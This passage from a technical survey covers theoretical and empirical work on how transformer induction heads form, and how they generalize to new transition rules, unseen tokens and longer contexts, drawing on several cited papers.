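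Nichani and colleagues prove this for every prior that meets their conditions. For the previous position, $g_{ij}$ equals the $\chi^2$ mutual information, a measure of how much one token reveals about another. By the data processing inequality, a token further back can't reveal more about $z_i$ than its parent does, because its influence has to pass through the parent. They also show that for positions before the parent,

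$$g_{ij} \le \tfrac12 I(z_i; z_{i-1}) + \tfrac12 I(z_i; z_j),$$

so these positions fall behind as well. The argument doesn't cover the position's own token, which reveals everything about itself. Here the uniform average table helps, because it makes the benefit exactly zero. Once the previous position is ahead, it stays ahead until it has nearly all the attention.

### How the second layer learns to match

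Each position now holds a copy of the token before it. Because relabelling the states doesn't change the prior, the gradient on the second matrix has one value for all matching pairs and another for all other pairs. Only the difference between these two values affects attention, so a single match strength $\beta$ can stand in for the matrix. In the Shakespeare experiments, by contrast, common characters got stronger entries than rare ones.

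Nichani and colleagues show that $\beta$ grows until it is of order $\log T$. Let $q$ be the final token, $n_q$ the number of times that it has occurred earlier, and $n_{qj}$ the number of times that $j$ followed it. A match gets $e^\beta$ times the weight of any other position, so the prediction is

$$\hat\pi(j|q) = w\,\frac{n_{qj}}{n_q} + (1-w)\,r_j,$$

where $w$ is the share of attention on matches and $r_j$ is the frequency of $j$ at all other positions. With three equally common states, $w$ is about 0.79 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.995 at $\beta = 6$. The trained model therefore comes close to predicting $n_{qj}/n_q$, the observed conditional frequency, as a statistical induction head should.

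### Why the error depends on the context

The ratio $n_{qj}/n_q$ involves only counts from the current sequence. Each time the chain visits $q$, it draws the next state afresh from the same row of the table. If the true probability is $p$, the standard error after $n$ visits is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.3$, this gives about 0.09 after 25 visits and 0.05 after 100. The result is the same whether or not the rule came from the training prior.

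The count would be nearly useless if $q$ came up only once in 1,000 tokens. The lower limit on transition probabilities ensures enough visits. If every entry in the table is at least 0.1, the chain spends at least a tenth of its time in each state, so a sequence of 1,000 tokens contains at least 100 visits to $q$ on average.

The condition also excludes rules in which "Jones" always follows "Barack", the textbook case for an induction head. Counting would work perfectly for these rules, since one earlier occurrence of the pair is enough, so the condition is stricter than necessary for the circuit to work.

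The theorem's bound is much weaker than the standard error. If $c\gamma$ were 0.1, $\log T/T^{c\gamma}$ would be about 3.5 at both $T = 1{,}000$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, which is too large to constrain a probability. The theorem proves that the error eventually vanishes, but the sampling calculation gives a better idea of its size.

### Smoothing brings the prior back

The ideal formula for pair generalization adds one to each count because counting alone isn't the best strategy on the training rules when sequences are short.

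D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how an induction circuit could do this. Some models place a beginning-of-sequence token before the text. If the second layer gives this token a fixed amount of attention, and the token contributes equally to every output, the prediction becomes

$$\hat\pi(j|q) = \frac{e^\kappa/S + e^\beta n_{qj} + m_j}{e^\kappa + e^\beta n_q + m}.$$

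Here $m$ is the number of non-matching positions, $m_j$ is how many of them hold $j$, and $\kappa$ is the attention score of the extra token. For large $\beta$, the formula amounts to adding $e^{\kappa-\beta}/S$ imaginary observations of each successor to the real ones. Without the extra token, it reduces to the earlier mixture.

The best number of imaginary observations depends on the training prior. If each row of the table comes independently from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$, the best number is $\alpha$ for each state. Small values of $\alpha$ produce rows dominated by one or two states, and $\alpha = 1$ makes all possible rows equally likely. Suppose a three-state model has learned to add one observation of each state and is tested on a transition with a true probability of 0.8. Its average prediction is 0.75 after 25 visits and about 0.79 after 100. This bias towards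 the training prior is smaller than the sampling error at 25 visits, and it shrinks with more visits.

If the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, the circuit can also give some weight to partial matches. With $k = 2$, for example, it can use past positions where only the most recent token matches, which helps when exact matches are rare. On a new rule, this helps only if contexts with the same most recent token still have similar successors.

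D'Angelo and colleagues derived the formula from weights they chose by hand. They did not prove that training finds these weights or that the result works on rules outside the prior. In their experiments, however, trained transformers with the extra token matched the ideal predictor for independent Dirichlet rows, so training seems to incorporate some of the prior.

### Several parents

Nichani and colleagues also described a circuit for tokens with several parents, and transformers learned it in training, but they left the convergence proof open. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) proved convergence for Markov chains of this kind. The first layer of their transformer has one head for each of the last $M$ positions. A specially designed feed-forward layer selects which sets of positions must match, and a single number sets the match strength in the second attention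 layer.

They train these parts one at a time with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. First the feed-forward layer selects a set of positions, then the heads focus on those positions, and finally the match strength grows. For sequences of length $L$, the result differs from exact counting by at most order $L^{-1/8}$.

The proof assumes that the copying heads are nearly formed at the start. With three heads, the initial conditions require each head to put at least 98.9 per cent of its attention on its own position, even in the most favourable case. The theorem is therefore mainly about how the model selects positions and learns to match them, and less about how previous-token heads form.

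The selected positions may not be the true parents. Including more positions gives more information about the next token but makes exact matches rarer, and the gradient balances the two. If all combinations of states are equally common, the winning set $\mathcal{S}$ has the largest value of

$$\log I(\mathcal{S}) - |\mathcal{S}| \log d,$$

where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $I(\mathcal{S})$ is the mutual information between the positions in the set and the next token, averaged over the prior. With three states, adding a second parent pays off only if it more than triples the information. A model might therefore learn to ignore a parent that seldom matters in training but is crucial under a new rule. A longer context would not correct this.

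Chen and colleagues state no theorem for rules outside the prior, but they tested some. They trained on rules with $\alpha = 0.01$, most of which are nearly deterministic, and tested on flatter rules with $\alpha$ up to 0.2 and the same parents. The loss generally fell as sequences got longer, as one would expect from counting. Flatter rules are harder to predict, so losses at different $\alpha$ aren't directly comparable.

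### Nineteen directions, three of which matter

Muşat and colleagues train the whole network at once, but on a version of the item-label task in which each of the $N$ items is followed by its label. The items and labels are random vectors of dimension $D$. Randomly drawn position vectors link each label to its item, so the model can't solve the task by learning where the answer usually is.

Their model has $28D^2$ parameters, which is 114,688 for $D = 64$. They prove that training from zero on unlimited data moves only within a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the value of $D$. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all items and labels together by an orthogonal matrix $E$ leaves the data distribution unchanged, so a block $G$ of the expected gradient that compares items with items must satisfy

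$$G = E\,G\,E^\top$$

for every such $E$. If $E$ flips the sign of one coordinate, the off-diagonal entries in its row and column change sign, so they must be zero. If $E$ swaps two coordinates, the corresponding diagonal entries trade places, so they must be equal. This leaves only a multiple of the identity. Blocks that link items to positions must be zero, because the two can rotate independently. Since the weights start at zero and every step adds a gradient of this form, they keep the form throughout training.

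Only three of the 19 parameters became large in the experiments. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the query attend to the label whose item matches, and the third sends that label to the output. Training these three alone produced an induction head slightly sooner than training all 19.

The proof of the quadratic formation time mentioned earlier covers training with only these three numbers. The output weight forms first, in time proportional to $N$. Matching then takes time proportional to $N^2$, because the first layer still averages over the whole context. Attention from labels to items forms last, but quickly once matching works.

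This second proof also assumes that all vectors are orthogonal and that the query always refers to the last pair. Neither theorem covers out-of-distribution generalization. Weights that are multiples of the identity would compare unfamiliar items just as well as familiar ones, but the symmetry argument assumes that the training items cover all directions equally.

### A fixed rule and a slow induction head

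In *How Transformers Get Rich*, the transition rule is the same for every sequence. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the target has two separate outputs: the number two places before the last, and what an induction head would return. Training covers six parameters, and the first layer is trained before the second.

The theorem gives the length of the plateau before the induction head forms:

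$$T_{\text{plateau}} \asymp \frac{(1+\alpha^*)^2\, L \,\log(1/\sigma)}{w^{*2}},$$

where $L$ is the sequence length, $\alpha^*$ the weight of the simple output relative to the other, $\sigma$ the initial size of the parameters and $w^*$ the strength of matching in the target. Raising $\alpha^*$ from 1 to 3 makes the plateau about four times as long. This isn't a race for the same error, because learning one output leaves the error on the other unchanged. The induction head is slow mainly because its signal is weak and its key and query weights both start small, and each needs the other to grow.

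| Work | Data | Network | Training | Result | Claim for rules outside the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | A new rule for each sequence, one parent per token | Two attention layers, two trainable matrices | Gradient descent, first layer then second | Finds the parents and nears the minimum loss | Small error on any rule with entries of at least $\gamma/S$ and the same parents |
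| Chen and colleagues | A new rule for each sequence, several parents | Two attention layers and a special feed-forward layer | Gradient flow in three stages | Converges to counting after matches on selected positions | None proved; tests on flatter rules |
| *How Transformers Get Rich* | Gaussian numbers, fixed target | Two attention layers, six parameters | Gradient flow, first layer then second | Four phases and the length of the plateau | None |
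| Muşat and colleagues | Random items and labels | Two attention layers and a linear output | All weights together; three parameters for the timing result | 19-dimensional subspace; formation time of order $N^2$ | None |
| D'Angelo and colleagues | A new rule for each sequence, $k$ parents | Two attention layers, $k$ heads in the first | None in the proof | A construction for smoothed counting | None proved |

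### Which assumptions the guarantee needs

The theorem of Nichani and colleagues depends most on its restricted weights, which only let the model copy tokens from the context. An ordinary transformer trained on the three circular chains could memorize their transition tables instead, as the networks of Gibson and colleagues did with small sets of chains. Because the restricted model can't memorize, the theorem has no diversity threshold and can't explain why real networks have one.

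An attention-only transformer was also trained without these restrictions, and exactly the weights in the reduced model grew large. But each sequence had a new transition rule drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, so there was no small set of transition tables to memorize.

The symmetric prior makes the proof easier, but it also affects what the circuit learns. If the prior contained only chains like the staying one, attending to a position's own token would have a benefit of 1.4, compared with 0.98 for the previous token. The first step would then favour the wrong position, because copying the current state is already a good guess. If the states were not interchangeable, rare ones might also get weaker matching, which would show up under a new rule that made them common. Small departures from symmetry are probably harmless, since the previous position has a clear advantage in the example.

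Layerwise training mostly makes the proof easier. The error on a new rule depends on the final weights, not on the order in which they formed. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer before the second, while the first layer comes last in Muşat and colleagues' model. The fixed order works because the second layer starts with a slight preference for matches. When Chen and colleagues trained all parts of their model together, it first selected a wrong set of positions. The correct set later became dominant, but its weight reached only about 0.6 instead of 1.

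Unlimited data also simplifies the proof by removing noise from the gradient. A large finite sample should be enough to distinguish a benefit of 0.98 from one of 0.34, though Nichani and colleagues don't say how large it would need to be.

The guarantee also requires each token to have the same parents under the new rules as in training. If each token instead depended on the one two places back, the trained circuit would still count what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and more context would only make its estimate of the wrong probability more precise.

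## Tokens never seen in training

The guarantees for new transition rules cover only tokens seen in training. With a new token, an induction head must compare vectors that never occurred in training. Whether it can do so depends on the matrix $M = W^2_{QK} W^1_{OV}$, which scores how well the current token matches the token before each earlier position.

In the calculations for the trigger task, training adds an outer product to this matrix for every token that the model has to match. Suppose it has done so equally for $K$ tokens with unit-length embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_K$. The matrix, and the score of a new token $x$ matched with itself, are then

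$$M = \sum_k x_k x_k^\top, \qquad x^\top M x = \sum_k (x_k \cdot x)^2.$$

If $x$ is orthogonal to every training token, this score is zero. The identity matrix would give every unit vector a score of 1.

With enough variety in the training items, the sum approaches a multiple of the identity. The outer product of a random unit vector with itself in $D$ dimensions is $I/D$ on average, so $K$ of them add up to roughly $(K/D)\,I$. Nguyen and Reddy's task has 10,000 items in 63 dimensions, which gives a factor of about 159. A training item then scores about 160 against itself and a new item about 159, while two different items typically score within about 20 of zero. A matrix that contains only stored pairs can therefore test whether two items are the same, even if they never appeared in training.

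With only 20 items in the same 63 dimensions, a training item scores about 1.3 and a new one about 0.3. If we scale the matrix so that a training item scores 6, as in the "Barack" example, a new one scores about 1.5. Among seven tokens, the training item then gets 98.5 per cent of the attention, while a new one in its place gets about 42 per cent.

One-hot vectors are the worst case, because every token has its own dimension. Training on 9,999 of 10,000 tokens still leaves the last one with a score of exactly zero. Training on more tokens helps only if their vectors cover the directions of new tokens.

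This is why Kawata and colleagues' guarantee, which is for one-hot tokens, doesn't extend to new triggers. For a new trigger, the matching term disappears but the positional links remain. The model would probably copy from the middle of the sequence, even if the training gaps varied enough to produce an induction head for familiar triggers.

### Items outside the training span

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, calculated what happens when coverage is partial. In their task, each prompt lists items $x_i$ with values $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, where $w$ changes from prompt to prompt. The query repeats one of the items, and the model has to give its value. Training uses $K$ orthonormal items $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and testing uses a different orthonormal set $u_1, \dots, u_K$. Items are equally common within each prompt.

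The model has one attention layer with a trainable key-query matrix $Q$. Its success depends on two attention weights:

$$\alpha_{u} = u^\top Q\, u, \qquad \beta_{u',u} = u'^\top Q\, u.$$

The first scores the query against its own copy, and the second scores it against a different item. If $a_n$ is the resulting share of attention on item $u_n$, the error for the query $u_k$ is

$$L_{u_k} = \frac{1}{2K}\Big[(1-a_k)^2 + \sum_{n \neq k} a_n^2\Big].$$

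Their formulas for the trained weights amount to

$$u'^\top Q\, u = c\,\big(u'^\top P u - (u' \cdot \bar v)(u \cdot \bar v)\big), \qquad P = \sum_k v_k v_k^\top, \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_k v_k.$$

The matrix $P$ is again a sum of outer products. It leaves combinations of training items unchanged and sends anything orthogonal to them to zero. The other term removes the direction of the training average. Every training item has the same component along that direction, so the component can't help the model tell items apart, and training never builds a match along it.

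With four items and a target training loss of 0.01, $c$ is about 3.07, which gives:

| Query | Score for its copy | Score for other items | Attention on the right item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training item | 2.30 | −0.77 | 88% |
| Test items orthogonal to all training items | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| $(v_1+v_2+v_3+v_4)/2$, the scaled training average | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| $(v_1+v_2-v_3-v_4)/2$ | 3.07 | 0 | 88% |

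When test items are orthogonal to the training items, the model averages evenly over all items and does no better than guessing. The same happens within the training span if the query equals the scaled average of the four training items, though another new combination of those items works as well as in training. For tokens, orthogonality is probably the greater danger, since a random direction in a large span has very little in common with the average.

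This is one-layer regression, so it is evidence only about the matching step. As in Nguyen and Reddy's task, each item comes with its value attached, and the answer is a number instead of a token. Deng and colleagues also rotated the hidden states of BERT, a pretrained language model, and the error changed with the angle much as in their simulations. But BERT's task was to recognize paraphrases, which involves far more than matching.

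### Templates with replaceable names

Another proof covers new tokens even when they are one-hot encoded. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied template tasks in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*. A template is a string with placeholders and a fixed label. For example, "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" has the label $+1$, and the same program ending in "print(β)" has the label $-1$. Each training example fills the placeholders with different variable names, and the test uses names that never occur in training.

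They analysed an infinitely wide transformer with one attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and trained only its final layer. All other weights kept their random starting values. For $n$ training examples and templates that can't produce the same string, the error on any new names is, with high probability, at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}},$$

where $\delta$ sets the allowed chance of failure and $C$ depends on the templates. The training diversity $\rho$ is one divided by the highest probability that any particular token fills a placeholder. If two placeholders draw uniformly from 1,000 names, each name appears in one example out of 500, so $\rho = 500$. Using 4,000 names halves the second term, whereas more examples with the same names leave it unchanged. The bound falls gradually, without a diversity threshold.

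The proof treats the trained network's output as a weighted average of training labels, with each weight depending on how similar that training string is to the new one. For example, a network might be trained to label "AA" as same and "AB" as different. The new string "CC" shares no tokens with either, so in a feed-forward network with a fixed, random hidden layer, it is equally similar to both. In a transformer, attention also depends on which tokens within a string match each other. This makes "CC" about as similar to the other training strings as "AA" is, so the network gives it the same label.

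This avoids the problem of stored outer products because training never changes the matrices that compare tokens. It proves that a transformer can recognize relations between new tokens, but not that gradient descent on the attention weights would produce a general identity test.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that ordinary feed-forward networks fail on new symbols even when all their layers train. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found that such networks can succeed if the symbols are fixed random vectors in $d$ dimensions. Four hidden units are enough to compute

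$$f(x,y) = |s \cdot (x+y)| - \rho\,|s \cdot (x-y)|,$$

where $s$ is a vector of ones and $\rho$ is now just a weight. For equal symbols, the second term vanishes and $f$ is positive. For different ones, $f$ is negative with probability $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, about 94 per cent at $\rho = 10$.

This solution compares all symbols along one shared direction, so the training symbols don't need to cover the whole space. Networks learned it from few symbols when training changed their hidden layer substantially. When the hidden layer stayed close to its starting values, the number of symbols needed could grow as $d^2$. The results for one-hot symbols and random vectors probably differ because a new one-hot symbol uses input weights that training never adjusted, while a new random vector uses the same coordinates as the training symbols.

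### When the answer is a new token

If the token to copy is also new, the model must both find the correct match and give a high logit to a token that was never a correct answer in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues isolated the second requirement with the simplest copying task, in which the input is a single token and the output is the same token.

There is only one token to attend to here, so only the value-output matrix $W_{OV}$ matters. When the input and output embeddings are the same vectors, the logit for copying $x$ is $x^\top W_{OV}\, x$. Early in training, the updates to $W_{OV}$ are combinations of outer products $x_k x_k^\top$ of training tokens. In a large embedding space, a new token is nearly orthogonal to every training token. The paper proves that as the dimension grows, the initial rate of improvement on a new token goes to zero, even while the training loss falls at a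 steady rate. Larger embeddings therefore make this failure worse. With $K = 100$ training tokens, the ratio $K/D$ of training tokens to embedding dimensions is 2 when $D = 50$ but only 0.1 when $D = 1{,}000$.

They proposed adding a trainable multiple of the identity to two matrices in each head:

$$W_{QK} \rightarrow W_{QK} + aI, \qquad W_{OV} \rightarrow W_{OV} + bI.$$

Every training token now strengthens the same number $a$ or $b$, and new tokens benefit too. With the change to $W_{OV}$, they proved that the loss on a new token starts to fall at a rate that doesn't vanish in high dimensions. On several template tasks, the changes reduced the data needed about tenfold. They also trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. The 288 extra parameters reduced its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 64.0 to 60.5 on a small dataset and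 from 16.8 to 16.4 on a larger one.

The theorems cover one layer, but the change should also work for a full induction head. With $aI$ in the second layer and $bI$ in the first, the matching matrix contains the term $ab\,I$, which matches any token whose embedding differs from the others.

### New tokens that become indistinguishable

That last condition can fail. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that the output vectors of unused tokens become nearly identical during training. Let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the vectors of two tokens that are never the right answer. They proved that after one step of gradient descent,

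$$\|W_i' - W_j'\| \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\,\|W_i - W_j\|.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ the weight decay, $r$ a limit on the length of the model's final vector, and $p$ the highest probability the model gives either token on a training example. Once $p$ is small enough, the distance shrinks at every step. If $\eta\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and $p$ is negligible, 50,000 steps reduce it to 0.7 per cent of its original size. The prediction errors also push both vectors in nearly the same direction, away from the model's final vectors. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the collapse also occurred with AdamW, even without weight decay.

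Many models use the same vectors for input and output, so the collapse affects matching too. Suppose all seven tokens in a text are new and each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9. An identity matrix that gives a true match a score of 6 now gives every false match a score of 5.4. The right position receives only 23 per cent of the attention, and the match strength would have to be ten times larger to restore the original 98.5 per cent.

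Lazić and colleagues tested transformers with unseen tokens on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", with up to 20 symbols and 40 rules. They trained 10-layer transformers to write out the reasoning steps, with symbols drawn from a pool of 150 to 9,600 tokens, and held back 100 tokens for the test. A standard transformer failed with even one new symbol, either ignoring it or writing a familiar one in its place.

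They then added copy attention, which passes the input embeddings of attended tokens directly to the output. When one symbol in a problem was new, models trained on pools of 600 or more did well early in training, but only the model with a pool of 9,600 continued to do well. When every symbol was new, copy attention failed at all levels of diversity. This fits the collapse explanation, since a model can distinguish one new token from familiar ones but can't distinguish several new tokens from each other.

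Freezing all embeddings at their random starting values prevented the collapse, and models with and without copy attention could then handle problems made entirely of new symbols. Copy attention improved accuracy or lowered the diversity the models needed. Freezing only the symbols' embeddings worked less well than freezing all of them, and this remains unexplained. The experiments also don't show which circuits are involved. A copying mechanism may make induction heads less necessary. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copy head repeated random sequences better than standard models, with 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. That test used tokens from the ordinary vocabulary.

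The Gemma 3 language models contain 99 deliberately unused tokens. The average cosine similarity between their embeddings is 0.78 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.24 in the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 for ordinary tokens. When Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90 per cent accuracy with unused tokens as symbols, compared with fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

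### Resetting the embeddings

A model can also learn to handle new tokens and then lose this ability while it still uses context for familiar ones. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested this by replacing token embeddings with random vectors, which the model's weights can't contain any information about. In one experiment, they took BERT-style models saved at different stages of training and gave them sentences such as "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective. At first, a classifier could tell from the model's internal vectors which random vector had replaced the noun and which the adjective, but by the end of training its accuracy had fallen to chance.

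They also trained small transformers to identify a noun and an adjective from their order and copy them in a pattern that depended on a query word. Accuracy with random vectors rose early and then fell to zero for every word distribution they tried. Most models still used context to some extent for familiar words. Weight decay, which had helped preserve in-context learning in earlier work, didn't preserve it for new tokens.

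Active forgetting did work. This existing method replaces all embeddings with new random vectors at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps, and it made accuracy on new random vectors nearly perfect. Each reset gives the matching matrix new vectors to match. A hundred tokens in 1,000 dimensions give $K/D = 0.1$, but a hundred sets of vectors for the same tokens raise it to 10.

Resets also interrupt the collapse of unused tokens' embeddings, which could explain why they help. In the logic experiments, freezing the embeddings prevented this collapse without supplying new vectors, and it worked. Preventing the collapse therefore seems to have been enough in that task, although a varied supply of vectors may still help.

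A model that keeps losing its embeddings can't store facts about individual tokens in them. Anand and colleagues therefore stopped the resets partway through training. With suitable settings, their models then memorized common words and used context for rare and new ones. In Lazić and colleagues' experiments, however, standard transformers lost their ability to handle new symbols soon after the resets stopped, while most models with copy attention kept it. The small transformers in the earlier study did have to copy new tokens, although Lazić and colleagues describe that study as not covering tasks that require copying. The difference in results may have more to do with the number of new tokens, which was only two per sequence for those small transformers and up to 20 in Lazić and colleagues' logic problems.

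When fine-tuning a pretrained model, Anand and colleagues replaced about 10 per cent of the tokens with random vectors and restored the original embeddings after each step. GPT-2 then did much better on simple syllogisms with a random vector as the subject, while ordinary fine-tuning left its accuracy low.

### Networks that ignore names by design

These methods all encourage a network to treat tokens alike, but *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) guarantees it through the architecture. Its transformer makes one copy of the input for each interchangeable symbol. In the copy for A, the network marks A as "this symbol" and all other symbols as "another symbol". It processes every copy with the same weights and combines information across copies by averaging. Renaming the symbols only changes the order of the copies, so the output is renamed in the same way.

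The network was trained on logic formulas with at most five symbols and tested on formulas with up to ten, some of which were also longer than those in training. It found a correct solution for 95 per cent of the propositional formulas, more than any baseline trained for the task, including a standard transformer trained on all ten symbols. The methods did about equally well on formulas about events over time, probably because reasoning about time was harder on these formulas than handling new symbols.

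The guarantee holds only if someone specifies which tokens are interchangeable. This is easy for variables in logic but not for most words in ordinary text. Computation also grows with the number of symbols, and the network can't output a symbol that doesn't appear in its input.

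## Contexts longer than those in training

An induction head that can match any token may fail when the text is much longer than those in training. Its previous-token head may not work at positions it wasn't trained on, and attention may spread over too many other tokens. A longer text is also more likely to contain both "Barack Silva" and "Barack Jones", in which case matching "Barack" doesn't identify a single next token.

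Each cause needs its own test, because testing on longer texts can change all three at once. Moving a short text to late positions tests the position codes. Adding filler without another "Barack" tests how well attention stays focused, provided the position codes work. Adding "Barack Silva" to a short text tests ambiguity.

In Wang and Sato's experiments, the previous-token head still worked at twice the training length with relative position codes but not with absolute ones. Even perfect position codes don't prevent the other two failures.

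### Attention among more tokens

If the right position has a matching score of $\beta$ and the other $n-1$ positions score 0, its share of attention is again $a = e^\beta/(e^\beta + n - 1)$. To keep this share fixed, the score must grow with the logarithm of the length:

$$\beta = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Each doubling of the text therefore requires an increase of about 0.69.

| Tokens | Attention on the right token at $\beta = 10$ | Score needed for 99% |
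|---|---|---|
| 256 | 99% | 10.1 |
| 4,096 | 84% | 12.9 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 16.1 |

Imperfect matching makes this worse. If we scale the earlier matrix built from 10,000 random items so that a true match scores 10, the false matches have scores centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Because the softmax is exponential, false matches scoring above zero add more to its total than those scoring below zero take away, and the right token's share of attention among 4,096 tokens falls from 84 to about 71 per cent.

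Whether dilution changes the prediction depends on what else the model has stored. In the earlier "Obama" example, the induction head had to add more than 6.2 to the logit of "Jones" for the model to predict it over "Obama". A head of strength 8 adds about 6.7 at 4,096 tokens, which is just enough, but only 1.4 at 100,000. At that length, the model predicts "Obama" even though the head still attends to "Jones" more than to any other position.

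Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a trained transformer can't avoid this. If the highest and lowest scores in a context of $n$ tokens differ by at most $\delta$, every attention weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. They also showed that $\delta$ has an upper bound that doesn't depend on $n$, as long as the model has finitely many possible input vectors. Attention outputs are weighted averages, so they stay within the region their inputs span, and feed-forward layers map one bounded region to another. Queries and keys are therefore bounded, and so are the scores computed from them.

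This limits the weight on any single position, but not the total weight on many positions. If one token in a hundred matches, a score of 10 gives the matches together more than 99 per cent of the attention at any length. Dilution is therefore a problem when finding a single "Barack Jones" in a long book, but much less so for a statistical induction head on a Markov chain, where the number of matches grows with the text.

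Veličković and colleagues also measured the spread of scores in two pretrained models while they processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In Gemma 2B, the spread ranged from 2.3 to 14.8 across heads and averaged 5.7. A head with the average spread could put at most 7 per cent of its attention on one token in that file, while one with the largest spread could still put 96 per cent on one token among 100,000. These values come from a single input, so the same heads may reach larger spreads on other texts.

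To test the effect on a task, they trained a model with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent on 16 items to 53.8 per cent on 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on 16,384. Dilution is probably only part of the reason. When more items come from the same distribution, the largest ones lie closer together, so the head is also more likely to rank the wrong item first. Putting all attention on the highest-scoring item would not correct those ranking errors.

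Veličković and colleagues sharpened attention after training by dividing the scores by a smaller number when attention was spread out. This raised accuracy only to 57.7 per cent on 1,024 items and 14.0 per cent on 16,384. When they used the same adjustment while fine-tuning Gemma 2B on thirty algorithmic tasks, it helped on nearly all of them.

Another option is to multiply all scores by $\ln n$. A match with an original score of $c$ then receives a share of

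$$\frac{n^c}{n^c + n - 1}.$$

With $c = 1$, this stays near one half at every length. With $c = 2$, it is 99.6 per cent at 256 tokens and higher at longer lengths. Standard softmax attention doesn't include this factor, but much of the theory of length generalization does.

### Which tasks should extend

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) scale attention scores by the logarithm of the length, which largely removes dilution. They ask whether a task has a solution that works the same way at every length, and whether a learner would find it.

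Their learner is an idealized selection rule, not gradient descent. For each context size $n$, it picks a transformer that is nearly the simplest among those that reproduce the target exactly on every input of up to $n/2$ tokens. The complexity measure includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention that depends only on positions, which discourages accidental links between positions farther apart than any in training. The rule selects only from models whose use of position stays the same when the whole text shifts.

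Huang and colleagues prove that this learner succeeds if a single "limit transformer" can perform the task at every length. A limit transformer is a mathematical object with unlimited context that can use position only periodically, as in "every third token", or locally, as in "the token just before". Limiting complexity leaves only a finite number of possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, which rules it out once training covers that length. Once the context size is large enough, the chosen model is therefore correct at every length up to $n$, though the proof doesn't give that size.

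An induction head meets the condition because its first layer needs only a local rule and its second layer matches tokens regardless of position. The framework therefore predicts that a model that learns to read next-token frequencies from the context will also do so in texts longer than those in training. The same circuit can copy a string with no repeated symbols, because each symbol has only one successor.

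When a model copies an arbitrary string, repeated symbols can make the next symbol ambiguous. In *a b a c a d*, "a" is followed once each by "b", "c" and "d", so an induction head that matches only the last symbol can't determine which of them to copy after an "a". Matching the last two symbols helps, because "c a" occurs only once and is followed by "d". But with a fixed alphabet, a long enough string must repeat some runs of two symbols, and an even longer one must repeat some runs of three.

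Huang and colleagues use a communication argument, as Sanford and colleagues did for one-layer models, to show that no limit transformer can get around this. Alice holds the first half of a text of length $2N$ and Bob holds the second. In a limit transformer, keys fall into a number of groups that doesn't grow with the length, so Alice only needs to send one total per group. The totals take on the order of $\log N$ bits, too few for Bob to reconstruct an arbitrary string of $N$ symbols, which contains on the order of $N$ bits.

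The version of the induction task that returns only the *most recent* successor may also be hard to extend to longer contexts. Huang and colleagues describe many length-generalizing tasks in a small programming language called C-RASP, and they prove that no C-RASP program can decide whether the last symbol other than "e" was "b". Finding the latest successor of "Barack" is similar, since it requires ignoring all earlier successors and everything after the latest one. This doesn't prove that the induction task is hard to extend, because limit transformers might be able to do more than C-RASP programs.

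Huang and colleagues tested the predictions by training ordinary transformers with AdamW on inputs of up to 50 tokens and testing them on up to 150. Each input started at a random position, so training also covered the position vectors beyond 50. The models copied longer inputs well when no symbols repeated, but poorly when some did. Across 17 formal languages, they generalized on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. The tests cover only three times the training length. Huang and colleagues also chose model settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so the results from 101 to 150 are the cleanest evidence.

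### How long the training texts must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculate a training length sufficient for generalization to longer inputs. They compare two limit transformers, one for the target and one for the learned model. If the two models' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input of up to $N$ tokens, and $N$ is large enough, the difference stays of order $\varepsilon$ at every length.

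They prove this by replacing any long text with a short one on which both models behave almost as they do on the original. For a single layer without position codes, this mainly means keeping the proportions of the tokens. If a million-token text is 40 per cent "a" and 60 per cent "b", a short text with the same proportions is enough. For two layers, the short text must also preserve which tokens appear next to each other, because a previous-token head reads pairs. Izzo and colleagues therefore sample whole blocks of the long text instead of single tokens. With $n$ sampled tokens, the error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many tokens.

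For two-layer models, the sufficient length is

$$N \lesssim \left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\max(1/\gamma,\,3)}.$$

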